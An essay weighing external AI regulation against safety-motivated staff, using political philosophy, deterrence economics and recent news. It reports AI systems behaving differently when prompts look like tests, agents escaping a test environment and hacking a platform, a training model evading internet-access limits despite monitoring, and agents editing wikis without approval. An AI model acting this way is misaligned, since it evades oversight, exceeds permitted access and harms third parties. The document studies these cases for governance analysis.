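# Whether external regulation can secure safe AI development without safety-motivated staff

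## What the question asks

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence can harm many people besides their customers, and governments have begun to regulate them. Some people who work on AI governance think that laws, liability and outside review can make these companies act safely, whatever the people inside them want. Others think that safety depends on staff who care about it, because outsiders see too little of the work and can write rules for too little of it. Still others think that neither regulation nor such staff can work without the other.

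Some decisions that affect safety are left to staff because no rule covers them. For example, suppose an engineer at an AI company is checking a new model the day before its launch. The model has passed the company's safety tests, which include several hundred requests for dangerous help that it ought to refuse. She rewords a dozen of them to look less like test questions, and the model answers three. This may be noise, her rewording may have made the requests milder, or the model may refuse only when a prompt looks like a test. A proper check would take a week. No rule requires her to tell anyone, so she can try to delay the launch, leave a note that nobody will read before morning, or say nothing.

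Existing law would probably not cover her case. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four kinds it lists involve harm that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which three odd answers are unlikely to do. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. Legislators may have done this because a duty to report every odd result would overwhelm the office that receives the reports.

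Something close to the engineer's case happened in April 2025 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers said an updated model "felt" slightly off. The formal evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but no pre-launch evaluation measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with whatever they say. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, began withdrawing it on 28 April, and later judged the launch a mistake.

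The testers' hunch looks a little more convincing in hindsight than it did at the time. Odd models often turn up in development and it is hard to say what is wrong with them, as a commentary on the episode in the newsletter Interconnects pointed out. A company that stopped for every hunch would therefore release very little. The people who approved the launch gave the numbers more weight than the hunch, but OpenAI's account does not suggest that they were indifferent to safety.

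### Regulation from outside

External regulation means the constraints and incentives that outsiders impose on a developer: statutes, fines, liability, and mandatory audits and reviews. A company's own launch checklist is not external regulation, though a statute may require one.

External regulation takes three main forms. Rules with penalties specify required conduct in advance and are meant to make a breach cost more than compliance. Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it occurs, which gives a company that expects to pay a reason to prevent it. Review before or during development lets someone with no stake in the launch date look for dangers while there is still time to act on them.

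The dispute is mostly about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Where the frontier begins is a matter of convention. California's bill counts models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts systems that perform no more than a year behind the best. A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices. It may examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

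A review timed to the launch can still come too late, because the engineer's colleagues may already have been using the new model for weeks. A developer's use of its own models inside the company, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover it because, they argue, a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer.

### Reasons for acting safely

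Suppose the engineer does report what she saw. She may do so because she fears a penalty if the result comes out later. She may accept her employer's or the state's rules as legitimate and follow what she takes to be their intent. Or she may have safety motivation, meaning that she wants the system to be safe for its own sake and would want this even if there were no rules.

Where a clear rule exists and someone enforces it, all these reasons lead to the same act, and an observer cannot tell them apart. In her case, they lead to different acts. A company moved only by penalties compares the cost of a precaution with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a week's delay costs $2 million and the fine for concealment is $10 million, delaying is cheaper only when the chance of detection exceeds 20%. When one engineer knows of the result and no rule covers it, the chance is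 far lower than that. At least with individuals, raising the fine is a poor substitute for detecting more violations. Feldman's *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, a chapter of a book on voluntary compliance, cites work by Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues in which frequent inspection with low fines deterred violations better than an economically equivalent policy.

Respect for legitimate rules does not help much either, because no rule covers this case, although someone who takes a law's purpose seriously might stretch the law to fit. Safety motivation gives the engineer a reason to speak up, but not the week she needs or the authority to delay a launch. It also does not help her tell a real danger from a false alarm.

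Researchers who study compliance usually divide motives differently. Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, tested calculated, normative and social motives among Danish farmers, along with the farmers' capacity to comply and their awareness of the rules, and found that awareness played a critical role. The Nielsen–Parker model, as the handbook *Regulatory Theory* presents it, has economic, social and normative motives. May (2004), in *Compliance Motivations*, a study of homebuilders and building codes, contrasted fear of the consequences of a violation with "affirmative" motives, which combine good intentions with a sense of obligation to comply. Combining the two does little harm when a building code covers most of what matters. For the engineer, the difference between them is the main point, because a sense of obligation to comply gives no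 guidance where no rule applies.

The word "intrinsic" has more than one meaning. Feldman notes that legal scholars count a belief in the law's legitimacy as an intrinsic motive, whereas the psychologist Edward Deci's stricter definition covers only doing an activity for its own sake. The engineer's concern would not meet Deci's definition, since she cares about the outcome and may well dislike filing the report. Feldman also warns that people often comply for several reasons at once and that outsiders can rarely identify the dominant one. He therefore defines voluntary compliance as compliance without state coercion, whatever the motive. For the dispute over AI, this means that good conduct is weak evidence of what staff want when enforcement is strict, and stronger evidence when nobody could have punished them for acting differently.

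Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguished extrinsic measures, which induce developers to act safely even if they do not want to, from intrinsic measures, which encourage them to want to. His intrinsic measures include cultivating social norms among researchers, sending messages through people they respect, and stigmatizing AI that does not benefit society. All external regulation is extrinsic, as is a bonus that a company pays its own staff for careful work. These terms classify measures rather than motives, so an engineer may comply with an extrinsic measure for any reason. Baum thinks that developers' reactions to such a measure can decide whether it succeeds.

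Safety culture is an organisation's shared habits and priorities that decide how it treats risk when safety conflicts with speed or cost. The term comes from nuclear power. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986 after reviewing the Chernobyl accident. Their definition, published in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), requires that safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. A later IAEA leaflet describes the visible part of a culture as "the way we do things around here". *Safety Culture* holds that good practices are not sufficient "if applied mechanically". The questions it recommends staff ask before a task include whether there are any unusual circumstances, and it advises them to stop and think if a problem arises.

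The IAEA's advisers saw culture and regulation as compatible. They placed legislation at the top of their scheme and expected managers to use rewards, audits and sanctions, though never in a way that leads people to hide errors. Culture also differs from individual motives. An engineer who mainly wants her colleagues' approval will report an unexpected result at a company where they admire such reports, but not at one where they admire shipping on time.

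AI companies have written little about risk culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve developers, and eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The scores assess the policies, so they are only indirect evidence of how staff behave.

### Three different claims

People who argue about regulation and motive often run together claims that need quite different evidence.

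The boldest claim is that well-designed regulation, through rules, liability and review, is enough to make a developer act safely even if nobody who works there cares about safety. One clear case of a developer causing grave harm under well-designed and enforced regulation could seriously weaken this claim, if someone on the staff had noticed the danger but had no external reason to report it. A defender can always reply that the regulation must have been badly designed. The reply is fair if the defender can describe a better design that would have caught the danger and that relies only on what a regulator could have known beforehand. Without that condition, no accident could count against the claim.

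Some critics of regulation go to the other extreme and say that safety motivation is necessary throughout the staff. The IAEA's advisers came close to this when they wrote that the highest level of safety requires everyone's dedication to the common goal. But a plant may be acceptably safe below the highest level. The advisers were also giving their expert judgement and had not compared dedicated workforces with indifferent ones. An organisation that does hazardous work and has a long, good safety record would count against the claim if many of its employees came for the wages and followed the procedures. Accidents at companies with indifferent staff would support it only weakly, since such companies may also have poor managers and small safety budgets.

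A more modest claim is that only people in certain posts need to be motivated by safety, such as the executive who approves a launch, the head of testing, or whoever decides what an outside evaluator may see. This claim would be wrong if companies stayed safe under close outside supervision with indifferent people in those posts, and its list of posts would be too short if serious failures kept starting with people in other jobs. Its defenders therefore have to name the posts before an accident happens. The engineer is an awkward case for them, because she may hold no special post and yet, for one evening, be the only person who knows about a problem. The difficulty at OpenAI was different, because the testers noticed the problem and spoke up, but other people made the decision.

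When staff who care about safety fail to stop a bad launch, this shows that their concern is not sufficient, but it may still be necessary. Similarly, a new law that improves a company's conduct may have worked only because enough people in the company already wanted what it required. California's legislators wrote in their bill that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". This does not mean that safety depends on developers' motives, because due care is a standard of conduct, which a developer can meet merely out of fear of a lawsuit.

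### Ordinary harm and catastrophe

Whether any of these claims holds may depend on what "safe" means. Safety can mean fewer ordinary harms, such as false medical information, faulty code or a chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions. It can also mean no catastrophes. California's bill puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

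A developer can learn from its failures when the harms are ordinary. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic update within days and then changed its procedure, committing to block future launches over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is qualitative. Regulators can count such harms, courts can award damages for them, and a method that halves their number is a success.

The same method may be useless against catastrophe. Suppose a developer's checks leave each launch with a 1% chance of disaster, independent of the others. Over a hundred launches, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If the 1% were instead the chance that an update makes the model flatter users, the developer could expect one bad update in a hundred and would withdraw it.

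OpenAI drew a similar line in its account of the sycophancy episode. It relied on real-world use to reveal subtle problems, but said it tests extensively before launch for the severe risks it knows about. David Robinson, who helped draft the company's framework for managing severe risks and left in 2026, thinks it still depends too much on correction after the fact. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote in *The Atlantic*, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The company replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's underlying argument, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, is that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown. No such loss has occurred,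 so nobody can check his argument against a record, and this is a large part of the difficulty.

Unforeseen dangers are a difficulty for both regulators and safety-motivated staff. Regulators have often written rules only after accidents showed where they were needed. Conscientious engineers also learn a good deal from what has gone wrong, and they can overlook a danger they would have done almost anything to prevent.

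## The case that well-designed institutions are enough

The claim that regulation can make a developer act safely, whatever its staff want, is a modern version of an old idea about government. Several eighteenth-century writers argued that a state could keep its rulers and citizens in order without relying on their good character if it arranged its institutions so that each person's self-interest served the public or checked someone else's. Supporters of regulation can still draw on these arguments, although each writer claimed less than the famous quotations suggest.

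### Knaves, devils and ambitious men

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed a maxim he credited to "political writers" that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest, and should use that interest to make him serve the public. Otherwise people's only protection is the good will of their rulers, which is "no security at all".

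Hume did not think most people are knaves. He found it "somewhat strange" that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact, and explained it by how people behave in groups. A man who cares about his honour in private life can count on his party's approval for whatever helps the party, and he soon stops minding what its opponents think. An assembly that votes by majority will also follow the interest of its majority, even if some members are honest. Similarly, ten of an AI company's fifty engineers may care a great deal about safety, but if the people who approve launches care mostly about the share price, those engineers may have no effect on what the company does.

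Hume's main example fits the maxim less neatly. He thought the House of Commons could have taken over the whole constitution, because it controlled the supply of money. It held back because the Crown had offices to give away and many members hoped for one. But he wrote that this patronage carried the vote "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house", so even his model of a system that runs on self-interest included some honest people. He also doubted that a monarchy could ever fix the right balance of power, because a power that is too great in one king's hands may be too small in another's. He expected such differences to even out in a large assembly. There are only a few frontier developers, and their chief executives have a good deal of personal power, so his doubt about monarchies applies to them more than his expectation about assemblies does.

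Alexander Hamilton took the maxim from Hume, as noted in the National Constitution Center's edition of Hume's essay. James Madison defended the American constitution on similar grounds in *Federalist 51* (1788). He wanted to stop any one branch of government from gradually absorbing the others by giving the officials in each branch both the constitutional means and the "personal motives" to resist. An official who defended his own position would then also defend the limits on everyone else's.

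Madison wanted someone close by who would gain from stopping a bad act, whereas a fine makes the act expensive. An AI law could apply his idea by paying third-party evaluators more when they find serious flaws and giving them the power to delay a launch. An evaluator that hopes the developer will hire it again has an incentive not to find flaws.

Madison's passage on ambition is about officials who check other officials. He treated the government's control of the governed as a separate problem, which the passage does not solve. Branches of government also know a good deal about each other's business, while a regulator may know very little about what happens inside an AI company. Madison's best-known line, that no government would be necessary if men were angels, implies that imperfect people need institutions, but not that institutions are enough.

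Immanuel Kant went further in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that the problem of organising a state "can be solved even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent" ("a nation of devils" in other translations). The devils all need laws to survive, but each would secretly like to exempt himself. A good constitution sets their intentions against each other so that they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions, which makes them good citizens even if they are not good people. Kant expected people's morals to improve under a good constitution, but not to produce one.

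Kant's claim covers only public conduct. A devil in the engineer's place could keep quiet about the three dangerous answers and still look like a good citizen. The devils must also be intelligent enough to see their own interests, so his argument does not cover a company that badly underestimates the chance of a disaster. He argued that the problem of designing a constitution for them "must be capable of solution", but he did not describe that constitution. He also admitted that it is very hard to establish and even harder to preserve.

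### When it pays to comply

None of these writers worked out how strong a check has to be. Economists usually start from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who weighs costs against benefits. In the simplest version, a firm that cares only about its average return will comply when

pF > g

where p is the probability that someone detects and penalises a breach, F is the penalty, and g is what the firm gains by not complying. By this arithmetic, a 10% chance of a $20 million fine deters a firm as well as a certain fine of $2 million, and the government can employ fewer inspectors.

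Competition between firms makes compliance harder. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or careless. A careless firm saves time and takes customers from a careful rival, but if both are careless, accidents and distrust leave both worse off than if both had been careful. The table gives A's payoff first in each cell.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is careless |
|---|---|---|
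| **Firm A is careful** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Firm A is careless** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets 7 by being careless and 5 by being careful. If B is careless, A gets 2 by being careless and 1 by being careful. A does better by being careless whatever B does, so carelessness is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both firms are careless and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if both were careful.

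Now suppose that everyone at A cares about safety, and that A is careful whatever it costs. B earns 5 if it is careful and 7 if it is careless, so it stays careless. Having one careless firm instead of two may be a real improvement if the harms are ordinary, but much less of one if a single careless firm can cause a catastrophe. A earns 1 while B earns 7, so A will probably have less money for staff and computing power the next time they compete.

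If a careless firm is certain to pay a fine of 3, each firm does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival, a careless firm now earns 7 − 3 = 4, while a careful firm earns 5. Against a careless rival, a careless firm earns 2 − 3 = −1, while a careful firm earns 1. Both firms therefore choose to be careful and earn 5 without paying the fine, even if nobody at either firm cares about safety.

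Selfish firms would welcome this fine, because it raises their earnings from 2 to 5. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have both called for AI safety regulation, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* (2026). They may be sincerely worried, but their calls for regulation are weak evidence of that, since selfish firms would ask for the same thing.

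Regulators do not catch every breach, however. If they catch a careless firm with probability p and fine it F, the firm earns an average of 7 − pF against a careful rival and 2 − pF against a careless one. Being careful is the better choice against a careless rival when pF exceeds 1, but it is dominant only when pF exceeds 2, because that is the threshold against a careful rival. When p is 0.1, F must exceed 20, almost three times the most that either firm can earn. A firm with only 7 would be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the fine in full. If no firm can pay more than 7, the chance of detection must exceed 2/7, or about 29%.

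A fine too small to make both firms careful can still change the outcome. If pF is 1.5, a careless firm gets 5.5 against a careful rival, more than the 5 it would get by being careful. Against a careless rival it gets only 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by being careful. Each firm then wants to be careless only if the other is careful, so a stable outcome has one careful firm and one careless firm, as it did when A cared about safety and there was no fine.

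In the example, motives can work as well as fines. If the people who run a firm value being careful for its own sake at more than 2, the firm will be careful without a fine, and two such firms will do as well as two regulated firms. The fine's advantage is that a single law covers both firms, including one whose managers do not value being careful.

Even without a government, the two selfish firms in the example could keep each other careful if they are fairly patient and each can see what the other is doing. Real developers compete again with every new model, so each could threaten to be careless for good if the other is careless once. Let d be the value a firm puts on a payoff in the next round, as a fraction of the same payoff now. Staying careful is worth 5/(1 − d) to the firm and cheating is worth 7 + 2d/(1 − d), so staying careful is worth at least as much when d is 0.4 or more.

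Developers who openly agree to slow down can face antitrust lawsuits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to slow model development and are now being sued on antitrust grounds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for an antitrust waiver to let developers work together on safety, CNA reports. A regulator that imposes the same fine on every firm avoids this problem, because the firms don't have to agree on anything.

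### Why motives look unreliable

People who trust institutions also doubt that anyone can safely rely on good motives, even where they exist, partly because outsiders cannot check them. A careless developer has as much reason as a careful one to say that safety comes first, so what a firm sacrifices for safety is better evidence than what it says. In the example, a firm that stays careful gives up 1 if its rival is careless and 2 if its rival is careful. But a company may accept such a loss to protect its brand, and may stop once the brand no longer needs protecting.

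Safety motives can also weaken when staff leave, or stay the same while the gains from carelessness grow. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that OpenAI and Anthropic rapidly went from research institutions to companies likely worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A company with impatient investors and millions of customers may lose far more by waiting a month than a research group with nothing to sell. Its managers may therefore stop being careful even if they care about safety as much as before. A fixed fine can also become too small to deter carelessness as a company grows, but a legislature can set the fine as a share of revenue.

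Sincere people can also deceive themselves. An executive who believes her company is more careful than its rivals has a respectable reason to launch first, because otherwise a less careful one might. Her colleagues will probably agree with her, and they may all find it easy to dismiss outside critics, much as Hume expected members of a political party to do.

Self-deception also weakens some kinds of regulation. If the executive is sure that her model is harmless, she expects no lawsuit, so the size of the possible damages will hardly affect her. A rule that requires a particular test and fines the company for skipping it will influence her more, since she can hardly deceive herself about whether anyone ran the test. The argument from self-deception therefore supports rules about precautions much better than it supports liability for harm.

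A rule applies to every firm in its jurisdiction, regardless of what the firm's staff think or how often they are replaced. A national law may not bind a developer abroad, and legislatures can repeal laws as easily as companies can abandon promises. But outsiders can read a law and see when it has changed, while they have no such way to check whether a chief executive still cares about safety.

### Huang's appeal to liability

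Huang made his own case for relying on the law in a podcast interview with Ezra Klein, which *The New York Times* published on 23 September 2026. Much of it concerned OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, which had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that Nvidia has since bought. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang saw two engineering failures in the incident: the testers had not isolated the agents properly, and nobody had told the agents clearly enough which ways of reaching their objective were off limits. He thought a company should not release a product that isn't ready.

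Klein pointed out that these agents were not yet available to the public. According to Clubic's *IA dangereuses*, a French report on the interview, Huang answered that a lab must then find the cause and revise its testing. If the labs said they had no way to contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". His reasons, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, were the damage to humanity and the legal exposure: "it could be civil liabilities, it could be criminal liabilities".

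He did not ask for a new law to cover AI in general. "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations," he told Klein. "Apply it." He supported third-party safety auditors and would accept new rules for particular products, such as robo-taxis, if existing law left a gap. CNA quotes him as saying that companies asking for regulation should not also ask for relief from antitrust or product liability law.

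Klein raised a letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI labs, which described the intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down on its own. Huang replied that "these are companies with agency" and that any chief executive who believes a product is unsafe can hold it back. His reply does not address the competitive pressure. Both firms in the example can be careful, but carelessness pays better. Being able to hold a product back solves the problem only if managers want to be careful anyway, or if liability already costs a careless company more than it gains by being careless. Huang called the liability "incredible", which may be true of F, but the outcome also depends on p.

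Klein's counterexample, as Clubic reports it, was that legal liability did not stop bankers from taking the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis. Someone who trusts institutions could reply that the bankers thought punishment was unlikely, so the expected penalty, pF, was small however large F was. This reply is a fair defence of the theory, but it does little to justify relying on existing law, because it concedes that penalties that are severe on paper may deter very little.

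Huang also offered Nvidia as a model. He said it puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into capability, and he expects that balance to reverse. His figures suggest that a company may check its work thoroughly without a regulator when its mistakes cost it money. A customer who receives a faulty chip will complain to Nvidia or buy elsewhere. But the victims of an escaped agent may never have bought anything from its developer, and they can make it pay only by suing.

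Huang himself relied on good will at one point. According to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he guaranteed that Nvidia would close itself down if it ever lost control. He may well mean it, but Hume thought this kind of assurance worthless. Nvidia also sells chips to the labs and could lose sales if governments slowed them down, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but does not make the argument wrong.

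### What the argument needs

Institutions are enough only if someone can write the standard, outsiders can see breaches, someone can collect the penalties, and an enforcer is willing to act. The two-firm example assumes all four conditions. Current AI law, the economics of liability, and the record of other hazardous industries offer ways to test them.

In the example, everyone knows what "careful" means. A real regulator has to define it, and if the definition is vague, careful firms will sometimes pay fines too. If a careful firm is fined with probability q, it expects 5 − qF against a careful rival, while a careless firm expects 7 − pF, so being careful is more profitable only when (p − q)F > 2. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.05, the fine must exceed 40 instead of 20. If p and q are equal, no fine is large enough. A precise standard reduces mistaken fines but may leave out the danger that matters.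 For example, a law could require the engineer's company to run several hundred test requests, and the company would have complied before she reworded any of them.

Employees' self-interest can help outsiders learn of breaches. A law could pay employees a share of any fine that results from their report, which would give even those who care only about money a reason to come forward. If each person who knows about a breach has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 20% when one person knows and 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%, when ten do. But rewards can also tempt an employee to let a small problem grow until it is worth reporting. They also do little about dangers that no rule yet covers, because there is no breach to report.

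Whether anyone can collect a penalty depends partly on when it is due. After a catastrophe, the damages may far exceed the developer's assets, and in the worst case nobody would be left to claim them. A fine for skipping a precaution can be much smaller, and the developer can pay it before anything goes wrong. But to impose that fine, a regulator must have known in advance which precaution to require and noticed that the developer skipped it.

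Anyone who accepts Hume's maxim must allow that regulators, prosecutors and ministers may be knaves too. An inspector may hope for a job at the company he inspects, and a government may care more about its developers beating foreign ones than about their being careful. Madison wrote that a government must be able to control the governed and must also control itself. A legislature could apply this principle by dividing enforcement among bodies with different interests, such as a national agency, state prosecutors and private plaintiffs, so that a developer who wins over one of them still has to fear the others. This protects the public only if at least one of these bodies gains more from bringing a case than from leaving the developer alone.

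## The case that safety needs people who care about it

David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee who wrote that the time for trial and error is over, would not be satisfied with better rules alone. In "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he agreed with others who had recently left that AI companies are not nearly careful enough. But he wanted to talk about culture and "look deeper than specific rules or new laws", as quoted by People Matters.

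Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express. He is not a programmer. Talking Points Memo describes his job as explaining to the public what the technical teams had built and what its risks might be. This makes him a good witness to how the company prepared its launches, but perhaps a weaker one on whether a particular model was dangerous.

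His main criticism is that Silicon Valley lacks wisdom about dangerous technology and about "what it means to care for people". Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* also quotes his description of a safety approach that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wrote that his colleagues are smart, work hard and "try to make good choices", but that the company still fails to take enough care as it rushes from one launch to the next (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

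If he is right, OpenAI had plenty of well-meaning staff but lacked time and relevant experience. He and his colleagues seldom had the chance to consider big changes. He never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays quotations from the news site TechCrunch. The essay is therefore better evidence that an organisation can be careless even when its staff care about safety than that its staff need to care more.

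David Robinson wants frontier developers to run like nuclear plants or busy airports. In a radio interview, transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he imagined an aircraft mechanic who sleeps badly and ticks the wrong box, but whose passengers survive because airports have fail-safes. The same fail-safes would presumably protect passengers from a well-rested mechanic who did not care, so the comparison is at least as much an argument for good engineering as for good motives.

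Redundant checks help much less when they all fail for the same reason. Suppose three people check each launch and each misses a serious fault 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault one time in a thousand. Now suppose that 5% of launches are so rushed that all three sign without looking. Together they then miss about 5.1% of faults, roughly fifty times as many. Adding a fourth signature would hardly help, and a culture that puts speed first can make rushed launches common.

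OpenAI has had one failure of this layered kind. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an Israeli report on the essay, describes a model in training that got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, so the people who received the alert were the remaining safeguard.

OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's spokesman listed tighter security in research and testing, more work with third-party evaluators, and monitoring that catches worrying behaviour earlier in training. These are sensible responses to the incidents Robinson described, but they do not address his complaint that staff had no time to think. Adding safeguards could even leave staff with less time.

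Robinson does not think that culture can replace law. He wrote that "stronger incentives for safety" have to come from outside the company. When the radio interviewer asked him for an example of a safety rule, he described the kind of redundancy that airports have and said that government can "make that an expectation". Talking Points Memo, summarising his longer interview with Ezra Klein, takes his basic argument to be that government regulation is required. Engadget's headline, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, goes a little beyond the passage quoted in the article, which is about how companies should operate, but it is consistent with his general view.

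### What rules leave to staff

People write rules about hazards they have foreseen. The staff who work with a system are usually the first to come across a new kind of hazard. Noticing it, investigating it and reporting it all take effort, and nobody can demand that effort because nobody else knows the hazard exists. Staff who make the effort may also lose time, popularity or a promotion. So a company will learn of new hazards early only if some of its staff want to look for them.

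A defender of regulation could reply that a rule can cover a hazard without naming it. A law could require developers to investigate any unexpected result, which would seem to include the three dangerous answers the engineer got by rewording her test requests. But she would still have to decide that they were unexpected, when she could reasonably call them noise. Such a law would help her justify a week's delay, but if she didn't ask for one, a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that she should have.

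Staff are also not always the first to notice a problem. The Wikimedia Foundation reported that AI agents, which it believes OpenAI operated, had edited its wikis without approval and tried to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts. A company can pay for a search once it knows roughly what to search for. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, according to Bot Mutiny, and it has notified six Australian government sites. The reviewers may not care about safety. The argument that safety needs people who care about it is therefore most convincing for the period before anyone has described the problem, when there is no budget for finding it.

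Motives other than concern for safety could also lead someone to pursue an odd result, such as curiosity, a wish to embarrass a rival team, or the hope of publishing a paper about it. These motives help less when the result is dull, or when reporting it would delay that person's own project.

The person also needs the skill that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls security mindset. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue about computer security, contrasts it with ordinary paranoia. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines an attack, blocks it, and then imagines the next one. Someone with security mindset asks why the system should be safe at all, and tries to make its safety rest on as few assumptions as possible. For example, an ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts the file of users' passwords and guards the key. A programmer with security mindset stores only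 scrambled versions that are hard to reverse, so a thief who gets the file still doesn't have the passwords.

In the engineer's case, someone with ordinary paranoia would add her dozen reworded requests to the test, while someone with a security mindset would ask why anybody expected a model that refuses several hundred test requests to also refuse those of real users. A regulator that learned of the incident could require every developer to test with the dozen new requests. It could also demand a safety case that states its assumptions, but the quality of that document would depend on who wrote and reviewed it.

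Security mindset and concern about safety are separate traits, though. Yudkowsky took the term from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who illustrated it with a toy ant farm that came with a card to mail in for live ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone would send ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address you gave it. He seems to have been amused rather than worried. Many people who worry a lot about AI have only ordinary paranoia, and hiring more of them would produce longer lists of known attacks.

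### When rewards compete with the search

Economists have formalised the claim that rewards draw effort away from whatever cannot be measured. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides her effort between several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. One example is teachers who are paid according to test scores and may then neglect their pupils' curiosity, which the tests do not measure.

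Suppose an employee of an AI company has a free hour. She can spend it on the company's listed safety checks and earn 5, or search for unlisted hazards and earn nothing. Because she wants the system to be safe, the search is worth v to her, so she will search only if v is above 5. If the company raises the reward for listed checks to 8, perhaps because a regulator has begun to fine it for missing them, employees do more checks, but those whose v lies between 5 and 8 stop searching. Among 100 employees whose values of v are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the number who search falls from 50 to 20, even though they all care about safety as much as before.

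Holmström and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward should be. In the simplest case, the employer cannot measure the search at all and the worker does not mind risk. The best bonus for each unit of checking is then

b = B<sub>1</sub> − kB<sub>2</sub>

where B<sub>1</sub> is the value to the employer of one more unit of checking, B<sub>2</sub> is the value of one more unit of searching, and k is the amount of searching the worker gives up for each extra unit of checking. If B<sub>1</sub> is 6, B<sub>2</sub> is 8 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 2. If unlisted hazards become more dangerous, so that B<sub>2</sub> rises to 12, the best bonus is zero. Strong rewards for listed checks therefore make most sense when the list contains nearly everything that matters, which is more likely for ordinary harms than for catastrophes.

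The example exaggerates the problem by assuming that every hour of checking is rewarded. A law usually requires a fixed set of tests, and a company gains nothing by running them again. If the tests take 30 hours of a 40-hour week, anyone with a v above zero may search in the other ten. The problem returns if the company uses those ten hours to launch sooner.

Supporters of institutions can reply that a company should change how it pays employees instead of looking for unusual ones. If an employee earns 5 for an hour of work regardless of the task, everyone with a v above zero will search. Holmström and Milgrom similarly found that a fixed wage is the best contract for a job in which the unmeasured task is essential. They also recommended assigning easily measured tasks and other tasks to different workers, so that strong rewards for the first kind do not distract workers from the second.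 Separate safety teams, such as the Safety Systems team at OpenAI where Robinson worked, roughly follow this advice.

This reply still assumes some willingness to do the work, though less than critics of regulation tend to think. Holmström and Milgrom assumed that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that on a fixed wage they do not mind how they divide it between tasks. An employee with no interest in safety could meet both conditions, provided she does what her manager asks. But if searching is harder than checking, or reporting a hazard annoys colleagues, and this adds a disutility of 3 for her, flat pay will move only people with a v above 3. Putting her on a safety team does not help much, since her manager cannot tell whether she searched carefully and found nothing or did not search at all.

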